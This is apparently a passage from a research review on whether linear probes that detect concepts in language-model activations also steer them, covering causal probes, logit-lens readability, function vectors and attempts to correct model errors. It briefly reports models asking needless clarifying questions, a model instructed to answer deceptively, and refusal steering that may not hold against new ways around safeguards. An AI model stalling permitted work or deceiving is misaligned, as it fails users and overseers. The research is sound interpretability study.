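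The formula does not include any measure of how well $v$ separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Good detection and a large effect can therefore occur together, but the first does not guarantee the second.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 50 concepts. To find out how many directions the later layers respond to, they computed the matrix

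$$G = J^\top F J$$

where $F$ is the derivative of the step from scores to probabilities, and $v^\top G v$ is the squared capacity of $v$. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$, they calculated an effective number of sensitive directions, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. Ten equal eigenvalues and no others would give 10, and a single dominant one would give close to 1. The medians ranged from 23 for Qwen to 47 for Llama, in activation spaces with about 3,600 to 4,100 dimensions. The sensitive directions also changed with the context.

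A probe can find a difference between two sets of texts in any of thousands of dimensions, most of which have almost no influence on what the model writes next. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than the probes' directions, but in AxBench they steered more than twice as well, so capacity is unlikely to be the only reason they steer better.

Context limited the effect of every direction tested. When steering was gentle enough to keep the text fluent, 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had already been among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions gave a similar result. This suggests that gentle steering mostly raises the probability of tokens the model might have written anyway, although that is still a wide range, since Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2.5% of that is about 6,400.

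The best direction for a concept also varied with context. When Shafran and Geva calculated it separately for each context, the directions for the same concept had cosine similarities below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction that was ideal in one context kept at most 40% of the ideal alignment in another. This supports the view that a fixed vector cannot do what a prompt does.

One of their examples is the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They added a difference-in-means direction for green at different tokens. Capacity was highest at the final token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the direction at "green", seven tokens earlier, had an estimated effect on the probability of answering "green" that was 3.2 times as large as adding it at the final token.

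A larger test used 16,000 passages of web text and grouped the interventions by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each in the top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases in which all three were high, low capacity reduced the gain in concept probability by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment made the probability fall instead of rise.

These percentages partly follow from the algebra, because the predicted effect is the product of the factors. But the test confirms that the approximation holds for pushes of a realistic size, and that each factor varies enough in ordinary text to make steering fail. It measures the probability of certain words at most seven tokens after the edit, not the quality of longer text.

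### Probes that ignore what the model ignores

Shafran and Geva then trained a different kind of probe, which they call a causal probe. They averaged $G$ over the training texts for a concept and kept the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, between 3 and 4% of the dimensions. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the same examples, but after every training step they removed any part of its direction outside the span of those 128.

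Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved on all four models, with median gains of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. The steering score combined concept and fluency, as in AxBench. The researchers chose the steering strength on some prompts and tested it on others.

This is the most direct evidence that a better detector can be a worse steering vector. Both probes were trained on the same examples with the same objective, and differed only in which directions they could use. The unrestricted probe gained a little accuracy from directions that hardly affect the output, but lost much of its control. The restriction would also help if echo features are common, since the probe could no longer rely on copies of the concept that later layers don't use.

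However, causal probes often did no better than difference-in-means, which needs neither training nor derivatives. The restriction seems to fix a flaw in probes more than it extends what steering can do.

*Decodability is Not Causality* found a similar mixture of useful and useless parts within a single truth probe. Removing the probe's entire direction from Gemma 2 9B's activations flipped 18% of the model's True or False answers, even though most of the SAE features that pointed the same way did not influence the model.

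The paper ranks features by the inner product of the probe's direction $w$ with the feature's decoder direction $d_i$. What a feature contributes to the probe's score also depends on how active it is:

$$\text{contribution}_i = f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A feature with an inner product of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an inner product of 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. When the researchers trained a selection that took activity into account, removing 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe. The aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the 16 best features common to the probe's ranking and the model's, but removing the aligned features flipped only half as many answers.

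Sensitivity alone was also a poor guide. Removing the 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive flipped only 5.4% of answers. A feature can have a large potential effect but be inactive on most prompts, and removing it from those prompts changes nothing. A probe can therefore help find the features that affect the answer, as long as one also checks which of them are active.

### Separation as a predictor

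Other studies find that detection and steering go together. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how clearly examples of a behaviour separate from counterexamples:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference-in-means vector, and the denominator is the sum of the variances within the two groups. If the averages are 4 units apart and the variances total 8, the signal-to-noise ratio is $4^2/8 = 2$.

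The experiments covered 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Steerability was the rate at which a model's preference for the target answer grew with steering strength. Its correlation with the ratio was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Across all models, the correlation stayed at 0.74 with controls for differences between layers or between datasets.

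Part of the correlation may come from the length of the vectors. The researchers added multiples of $\mu$ without scaling it to a standard length, so a dataset with a longer $\mu$ got a larger push at the same multiple. On the personality datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models, squared length hardly correlated with steerability, but the full ratio still correlated at 0.65 and 0.70, so length does not explain the whole correlation.

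Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that clear separation makes it easier to find the right direction. They tested this on artificial activations made by adding up known directions, so they could compare $\mu$ with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two matched. This makes sense because if coffee texts are only slightly more about coffee than other texts, the average difference between them will consist mostly of accidental variation in other concepts.

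*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* similarly reports that, among 36 datasets, steering had a larger effect and backfired on fewer prompts on those where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the difference-in-means direction.

By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the distance separating the groups and how strongly a trait came through in the model's responses. Distance alone doesn't account for the spread within each group, so using it could hide a relationship that the ratio reveals. The results may also differ because separation predicts a shift between two prepared answers better than it predicts free text, which Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test.

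Results for individual probes are just as mixed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) removed one direction from each of three models. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest probe was significantly better than chance, so a statistically significant probe score doesn't show that removing the direction will change behaviour. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. The correlation was 0.004 for gender in Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT.

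### Reading through the model's own output

The kind of detector also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures readability at a given layer as the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first.

The main test used 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia. A difference-in-means vector pushed the model from one answer toward the other. Across the sets, the highest readability at any layer correlated with the largest gain in the target answer's probability. The rank correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

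A trained probe did not help identify which layer to steer. On five broader groups of prompts, it classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. One group contained sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate.

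The same contrast appeared in free text. The researcher tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer questions about London with Paris. Steering at the middle layer, where the lens could not read the answer, changed nothing. When steered at layer 22, where the lens sometimes could read it, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

The logit lens probably predicts steering success well because it resembles the last step of steering. It uses the unembedding matrix to read an answer from the model's activations. If the remaining layers change little, the same matrix turns a steering vector into a higher score for that answer. In Shafran and Geva's terms, being able to read an answer this way is evidence of capacity and alignment, whereas a trained probe's accuracy is not.

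Some of the correlation comes from concepts that the lens could not read and steering could not change. Without the sets whose readability was 0.1 or lower, the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.52 on Gemma 2 2B, though it remained at 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B. In one clear exception to the correlation, the lens could read whether a number was odd or even for about 27% of prompts, but steering toward "odd" raised that word's probability by less than 0.01. Passed through the unembedding matrix, the steering vector gave more than 13,000 other tokens a higher score than "odd". Most of the evidence also concerns control over a single next token, which is narrower than making a model honest or polite.

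### Steering without a readable answer

A direction can also steer well but detect poorly. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task without instructions or examples. To make one for capital cities, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of prompts with worked examples (countries followed by their capitals) and subtracted the average for prompts without examples.

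The study tested 12 tasks on six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, for a total of 72 combinations. Nadaf counted steering as successful if it made more than 10% of answers correct. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer, it placed the correct token among its top ten for more than 10% of inputs in the unsteered model. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, and only steering succeeded in another 10. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a function vector made the model name the right capital 88% of the time, whereas the lens found it for at most 5.6% of countries. The vector usually worked best in early layers, long before the layers where the lens could read any answers.

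The opposite case, in which the lens could decode the answer but steering failed, occurred only three times. That doesn't contradict the poor steering results for probes, because the lens detects only information already in a form the output matrix can use, while a trained probe detects much more.

Nadaf then tried a stronger decoder, a small nonlinear network trained to read the answer from the activations. Nadaf also trained the same kind of network on shuffled answers as a control. For the colours of objects, the decoder seemed to succeed on every model, but so did the control, because there are only a few common colours to guess. Judged against the control, the network decoded the answer in 5 of the 10 combinations, and no decoder worked in the other 5.

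These decoders were all meant to read out the answer, such as "Madrid". Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave nonsense when decoded with the unembedding matrix, with top tokens such as "deo" and "aber". A function vector more plausibly represents the task of naming a capital, and later layers then compute which one. The decoders weren't trained to detect the task, and a probe that was might have done so easily. The experiment therefore shows that steering doesn't require a readable answer at the layer where it acts, but not that a vector can steer toward something no detector can find.

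This also resolves an apparent conflict with the logit-lens study, where steering failed at every layer where the answer was unreadable. The vector in that study had to push the model toward one particular answer, whereas Nadaf's vectors changed which computation the model performed, early enough for the later layers to complete it.

### Success does not prove use

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against concluding from successful steering that the model itself uses the direction. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they separate three kinds of question, and evidence that answers one does not answer the next. The first is whether some activations correlate with refusals, the second is whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, and the third is what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activations had been different.

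Adding a vector and counting refusals answers the second question by showing that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested. It doesn't show whether the model normally refuses by the same means, or whether the effect will persist when someone tries a new way around the model's safeguards.

The vector that removed the code fence, for example, contains the output weights for an opening brace, so adding enough of it near the last layer would favour a brace regardless of how the model decides on a format. Steering can also work through one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described, which ordinary text never activates. Nadaf found that equally successful vectors differed in how they affected what the logit lens could read. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's success in reading the colours of objects from 1% to 92%. On Llama and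 Gemma, the tasks that the lens had been unable to read stayed almost unreadable, although the final answers were correct.

Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well an equivalence class. For example, a vector that makes a model refuse might represent harm, caution or just a habit of starting with "I cannot". All three explanations would pass a test that only counts refusals. To distinguish them, researchers could add the vector while the model judges how harmful a request is, or while it writes a story in which nobody refuses anything.

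Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model depends on it, though the result can still be misread. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the model was instructed to answer deceptively. Removing 16 of the features that both the probe and the model relied on changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from True to False. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influenced the answers, but removing them made the model say "False" more often and did not make it more honest. Someone who checked only whether the answers changed might have concluded that the features controlled deception.

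### Comparing directions within one behaviour

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two comparisons, which can give different answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared different behaviours, each with its own difference-in-means vector. Wu and colleagues compared different directions for the same concept, as did Shafran and Geva.

Suppose a probe for the concept of coffee has an AUROC of 0.99 and a steering score of 0.3, while difference-in-means has 0.97 and 0.6. For irony, which is harder to detect, the probe has 0.80 and 0.1, and difference-in-means has 0.78 and 0.2. Across all four directions, AUROC and steering score are positively correlated, but for each concept the probe detects better than difference-in-means and steers worse.

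One explanation that would fit most of the evidence is that steering fails when examples of a behaviour barely separate from counterexamples, because researchers then can't estimate any direction well. Once the examples do separate, many directions detect the behaviour almost perfectly, so detection accuracy no longer predicts which of them will affect the later layers. A low AUROC is then a good reason to expect steering to fail, but a high one is little reason to expect it to work. The null result across 50 behaviours is harder to explain this way, unless its measure of separation was flawed.

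To test this, researchers would need many directions, with a wide range of AUROCs, for each of many behaviours. They could produce these by mixing a probe's direction with the difference-in-means direction in different proportions, by adding noise, and by confining probes to more or less sensitive parts of the activation space. All directions should have the same length and act at the same layer, but the steering strength should be tuned separately for each. Researchers should then measure how much of the behaviour appears in freely written text at a fixed level of coherence. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows part of this design. It uses the same directions for detection and steering and accounts for their different lengths, but it steers with only three directions per behaviour.

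The analysis would then test, within each behaviour, whether directions with higher AUROC steer better. If they did, even among directions with equal capacity and alignment, the view that predictive directions are the wrong ones to push would lose much of its support. If capacity and alignment predicted steering and AUROC added nothing, that view would be right about why probes fail. If all the good detectors steered about equally well at their best strengths, the choice of direction would matter little, and the explanation would have to lie in how far the push moves the activation or in how earlier studies chose their strengths. The causal probes are evidence against this last outcome, because they steered better than ordinary probes whose strengths were tuned in the same way.

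## Can a model's errors be corrected with what probes read?

If a probe can read the right answer from a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one, we could try to use the reading to correct the answer. This is harder than making a model mention coffee, because the right answer differs from case to case.

If probes read information that the model doesn't use, corrections based on that information should have little effect. But control may fail mainly because a fixed vector makes the same change in every case, and then corrections that adapt to each case should work.

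### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

A similar gap appeared earlier in research on editing a model's weights. ROME, an editing method, replaces a fact by rewriting the weights of one layer. Its developers chose the layer with causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovered, the more of the fact those layers seemed to hold.

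Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and used ROME to edit each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain, but tracing also added at most 3.2 percentage points with other editing methods and goals. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

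A successful edit also doesn't show where the information is. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated Li and colleagues' experiment steering attention heads toward truthfulness. With difference-in-means vectors, steering the 16 heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than steering random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that each matched finetuning across all the heads, though none of the five had a very accurate probe.

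### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions could correct language models' errors in medical triage. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Physicians supplied the labels. The models had to say whether there was a hazard and recommend what to do.

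Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the share of hazards flagged depends on how readily the model flags cases, and AUROC does not. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was 96% for the probe and 70% for Qwen.

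They tried four kinds of intervention. One used Steerling-8B, a model with a layer of 33,732 named concepts that researchers can set by hand. The counts for Steerling cover only the cases that a physician wrote.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
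| Qwen, 20 SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Even switching hazard concepts off corrected some misses, which suggests that the edit mostly disturbed the model. However, before the edits, Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. The researchers trained their probes only on Qwen, so nothing shows that Steerling's activations held the information it failed to use.

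The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. The much larger SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 active per token. Changing 20 features out of so many active ones may have made little difference to the activation. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the edit. But no classification changed even when they clamped random features, so the edit may have been too small to matter or may not have taken effect.

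The last two interventions both add the difference-in-means vector from missed hazards to flagged ones, at neighbouring layers. At a strength of 1, each caused as many misses as it corrected, and so did a random direction. At layer 23, the net gain rose to 10 cases at a strength of 5, where a random direction had a net loss of 6, and to 15 at the highest strength tested. A higher strength might have corrected more. But the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they had used to compute it, and the counts don't include harmless messages that the steered model would have flagged.

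They also tried a prompt that told Steerling to look carefully for signs of urgency, such as allergic reactions or suicidal thoughts. They show the share of misses it corrected only as a bar in a chart, and they don't report how many correct detections it turned into misses. They did not try the prompt on Qwen, so the study can't show whether a better instruction would have led Qwen to detect the hazards it missed.

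Many of those misses were scoring errors. The researchers counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor", but Qwen often used other wording, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45% to 73%. The researchers argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But the vector came from comparing cases counted as flagged with those counted as missed, so it may partly represent the wording that the list recognised.

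The probe's score is also less impressive than it looks. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A rule that calls every physician-written case a hazard would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83. With activations averaged over all the tokens, the probe already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, so it may have relied mostly on vocabulary. It had also learned from about 320 labelled examples what the physicians counted as a hazard, which included privacy concerns and problems with taking prescriptions, whereas Qwen had only a short instruction.

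### Errors on questions the model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors where there is better reason to think the model could have answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu classed a wrong answer as overthinking if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right at least six times. Nearly all wrong answers were that long, so overthinking here just means getting a question wrong that the model usually gets right. Overthinking made up 31% of the errors. A language model sorted the rest into wrong facts (21.5%), faulty logic (34.5%) and unclear cases.

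A probe distinguished overthinking from the other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". Another distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength, most of them on 1,273 new questions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy. Steering with a separate direction for each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Steering every question along a direction common to all three kinds lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering did affect the model's answers, changing 38 to 56% of them in the conditions Liu examined more closely.

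Part of the difficulty is timing. At the end of the question, before the reasoning began, a probe could barely predict overthinking (54.4%, where guessing gives 50%). The signal develops as the model writes, but a fixed steering vector acts from the start, including on answers that would have been right. Liu also tried steering only when a probe flagged the answer as going wrong. This didn't help either, but the probe had been trained on finished answers and flagged 93% of intermediate tokens.

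Liu next removed the overthinking direction from the activations. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu argues that the direction therefore can't be merely correlated with errors and must overlap with something the model needs for its reasoning. This is a reasonable argument that the model doesn't ignore the direction, but Liu accepts that the direction may be necessary for correct reasoning, in which case it isn't a separate error signal that could be switched off. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because they usually carry very little of the activation. A modified version of the removal lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

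To explain why steering worked for refusal but not for overthinking, Liu compared how specific the two directions were:

$$\text{specificity}(v) = \frac{\|v - \text{proj}_{\bar v}\,v\|^2}{\|v\|^2} = 1 - \cos^2(v, \bar v)$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of the vectors for the three kinds of error, and $\text{proj}_{\bar v}\,v$ is the part of $v$ along $\bar v$. Overthinking scored 0.119, a cosine of about 0.94, and refusal scored 0.999. According to Liu, one can push along the refusal direction without disturbing other computations, while pushing along the overthinking direction affects everything the errors share.

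The comparison is less informative than it appears. The average includes the overthinking vector but not the refusal vector, and when Liu added the latter, the scores changed to 0.335 and 0.851. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would also score about 0.9998 but steer nothing, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a direction is useful. Liu offers the measure only as a hypothesis based on two cases. Steering also succeeded only modestly with refusal, raising refusals from 4 to at most 9 out of 50 borderline requests.

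A small network that computed a different change for each activation did slightly better, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. The gain was statistically significant, but the unsteered model's score varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run. None of ten prompts reliably improved accuracy. Taking the most common of ten answers raised it by 7.4 points, so the model could often produce the right answer.

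### Letting a probe decide when to steer

A vector that is wrong for half the cases may still be useful if something else selects the cases. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ASA* with tool calls, in which a model writes a special marker to run outside software such as a search engine. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe at layer 18 distinguished requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.9996. Yet the model called a tool for only 11.5% of the requests that needed one, and for 14.6% of those that didn't.

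Their method first classifies the request as maths, code, search or translation, and then combines a difference-in-means vector for that subject with a general one. The change to the activation is

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,v$$

where $g$ is 1 if a probe is confident that the request needs a tool, −1 if it is confident that it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The method makes this change once, at the last token of the prompt.

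| Condition | Tool called when needed | Tool called when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| Same push on every request | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| Probe sets the sign | 35.4% | 5.2% |

Without the probe, the vector made the model call tools more often whether or not it needed them. Using the probe to determine when the model called a tool raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed calls and false alarms, from 0.18 to 0.50. Almost all of the improvement over plain steering came from fewer false alarms, since the share of needed calls that the model made hardly changed.

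This is only a partial success, because the model still missed about 65% of the calls it should have made, although the probe could identify nearly all of them. A program that opened a tool call whenever the probe fired would decide when to call a tool better than the steered model does. The accuracy of tool names also fell from 96% to 74%. Wang and colleagues used filtering rules to sort requests from public datasets, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise what the rules selected.

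### Steering toward the answer a probe reads

A probe can also supply the answer itself. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list that paired nouns with action words, followed by a block of distracting text, and then asked for the word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were random and new each time, so the models couldn't rely on facts from training. When the probe's answer $\hat c$ differed from the model's answer $e$, they changed the activation to

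$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\|\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e\|}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for answer $c$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the push is half as long as the activation. It does nothing when the probe and the model agree.

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, from 32.3% to 75.2%. Random pushes of the same size repaired only 2 to 18% of errors, depending on the model. Steering toward the correct answer instead of the probe's repaired at least 88% of errors in six models, but only 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so even a perfect probe would have left many errors in those two models.

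The follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), repeated the repair at different points in Pythia-1.4B's training. At an early point, steering toward the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering toward the probe's answer repaired only 56. The two edits are identical when the probe is right, so the whole difference must come from cases where it was wrong. By the end of training, the counts were 241 and 174 out of 271 errors.

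These results support the view that corrections have to adapt to the case. They also fit the distinction between filters and patterns, because the probe was used only to choose the target, and the push was computed from differences between averages. But the task was unusually favourable, with one-word answers and a probe that read the answer directly. Liu's probes could at best detect that an answer was likely to be wrong, and couldn't identify the right one.

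Other attempts to act on signs of error have had similar trouble. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected when a value the model was relying on had been corrupted. Replacing the value lowered the probe's firing rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) found some information about correctness in the activations of reasoning models, but interrupting the models with a question did not consistently improve their answers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites another study in which steering along a correctness probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy.

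### Whether decodable means known

A successful probe does not by itself show that the model has worked out the answer and failed to output it, because the prompt usually contains everything needed to work it out. Given enough labelled examples, a classifier could learn to detect hazards from the words of a patient's message alone. A probe should therefore at least do better than a classifier given only the text.

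Ravulapalli and colleagues have stronger evidence. They kept the list of pairs the same and changed only which noun they asked about. The probe's answer changed to match, with accuracy 37 percentage points above picking one of the listed words at random. The models must have begun to look up the answer, because just having the answer in the prompt could not produce this result.

Even then, a wrong answer doesn't show that the information failed to reach the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha prove this with a counterexample. Suppose a model answers "tea" or "coffee", whichever it gives the higher score. Tea always scores 0, while coffee scores −1 when coffee is right and −2 when tea is right. The model therefore always answers "tea", and a probe on its activations could identify the right answer whenever the model is wrong. But the right answer can also be read from the coffee score, so the information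 did reach the output, even though the model never ranks coffee first.

They tested for this on Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores of the possible answers. On 193 errors, the first was right 14.0% of the time and the second 18.1%, and their prediction errors did not differ significantly. The test therefore gave no sign that information was lost at the last step, though with only 20 training examples per answer it could have missed a real difference. Qwen's missed hazards could have a similar cause. The model may have ranked the cases fairly well but had too high a threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities it gives to an alarm in each case.

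Repairing an answer isn't conclusive either if the probe supplies the correction, because the steered model may only be repeating the probe's prediction. Near the last layer, a large enough change to the internal state can make a model give almost any one-word answer. In *Legible Failures*, adding the difference between two words' output weights there repaired at least 99% of errors in every model. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies models that process images, instead replaces internal states with those from a similar input that the model answered correctly. This avoids relying on a probe, but the replacement states may already contain the answer.

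A better test is an intervention that contains no information about the answer. If the same intervention makes a model answer many different cases correctly, the answers must come from the model. Function vectors meet this condition, since one vector made Llama name the right capital for most countries. But they made the model do a task it had not been asked to do, whereas a test of error correction needs a task that the model was asked to do and failed.

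Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, come closest to answering this question. They gave models requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam", each of which required acting on one of three items. Even when only one draft fitted, most of the models asked which one the user meant at least 80% of the time. The researchers trained one probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous and another to detect whether the model was about to ask. In four of five models, the first probe correctly classified the request as clear even when the model asked anyway. Changing the activation along that probe's direction had no effect on whether the model asked.

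Changing it along the second probe's direction turned 72 to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most 1 of 74. The researchers set this coordinate to the same value for every request, so the edit contained no information about which draft to ship, and the model must have been able to determine that without it. In most of the models, the coordinate had to be set well beyond its typical level in cases where the model acted, but the replies were still well formed.

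The researchers also combined the two readings, steering only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask. This cut a simulated supervisor's workload by more than half, whereas an instruction in the prompt increased it. The task was small and artificial, and the study included only models that, given clear requests, sometimes asked and sometimes acted, which excluded 8 of 13 model families. In the fifth model, Phi-4, the ambiguity readings differed when it asked unnecessarily, so its errors may come from misjudging the request rather than from failing to act on a correct judgement.

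## Can an intervention keep the text coherent and match a prompt?

If steering damages text because it pushes activations off-distribution, moving them back toward the normal range should repair the text without losing control. If the damage comes from making the same change everywhere, steering fewer parts of the model or fewer tokens should also help. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026. Both reduced the damage, but few of the studies checked whether the improved steering could match a prompt.

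### Pulling activations back to the normal range

To correct an activation, one first has to know what normal activations look like. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* learns this with a diffusion model, the kind of network that image generators use to turn random noise into pictures. The researchers collected one billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model as it read web text, and mixed each activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

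$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $z_t$ changes from the activation $z_0$ to pure noise $\epsilon$. Given $z_t$ and $t$, the network learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Starting from noise and taking small steps opposite to the predicted direction produces a realistic activation.

To correct a steered activation, the researchers rescale it so that each coordinate has a typical size of about 1, mix it with an equal amount of noise ($t = 0.5$), and use the network to remove the noise in 20 steps. Suppose steering has raised one coordinate to 6, while ordinary text rarely takes it above 3. If the noise is −1, the mixture is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. A normal value of 3 with noise of 2 gives the same mixture. Because the network was trained only on normal activations, it will tend to move the coordinate to a normal value.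 Adding more noise allows a larger correction but also erases more of what steering added.

The correction itself does little harm. It raised the model's prediction error by 0.05 when applied to unsteered activations in the base version of Llama 8B, while rebuilding the activations with an SAE raised the error by 0.20.

The researchers tested the correction on 500 random SAE features, three personas, and positive and negative sentiment. In each case, the corrected text expressed more of the concept at the same fluency. They show this mostly as curves, but they also give pairs of strengths that left the text about equally fluent. For an evil persona, the strengths were 3 with the correction and 2 without it. They were 1.6 and 1.2 for positive sentiment, and 0.87 and 0.80 for SAE features. These figures overstate the gain in control, because the correction also removes some of the push.

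The corrected text could still be poor. Both evil settings scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, and one corrected answer about criminals ended with "the innocent will suffer with you as the pain they cause". The correction helped most when the push was longer than an average activation, which is when uncorrected steering does the most damage.

The SAE result is also relevant to the dispute over labels. The judge scored the text against each feature's published description, and the correction improved the results without changing any description. Some failures that look like mislabelling must therefore come from the intervention itself.

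The diffusion model is imperfect, so its partial repair doesn't refute the view that off-distribution activations cause the damage. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of activations, its samples were 5.93 from real ones on Llama 8B, while two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart. It also treats each token separately, so it can't detect a sequence of activations that each look normal but never occur together. Adding the same vector at every token could produce such a sequence. Training the diffusion model with more computing power improved steering, but halving the gap between its error and the lowest achievable error took about 60 times as much computing power.

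The researchers suggest that the diffusion model's error could also flag unusual activations. The error could then serve as an independent measurement of how far an activation is from normal ones, which the validity formula of Xu and colleagues lacks. If coherence fell as this error rose, regardless of the concept, the case for the off-distribution view would be much stronger.

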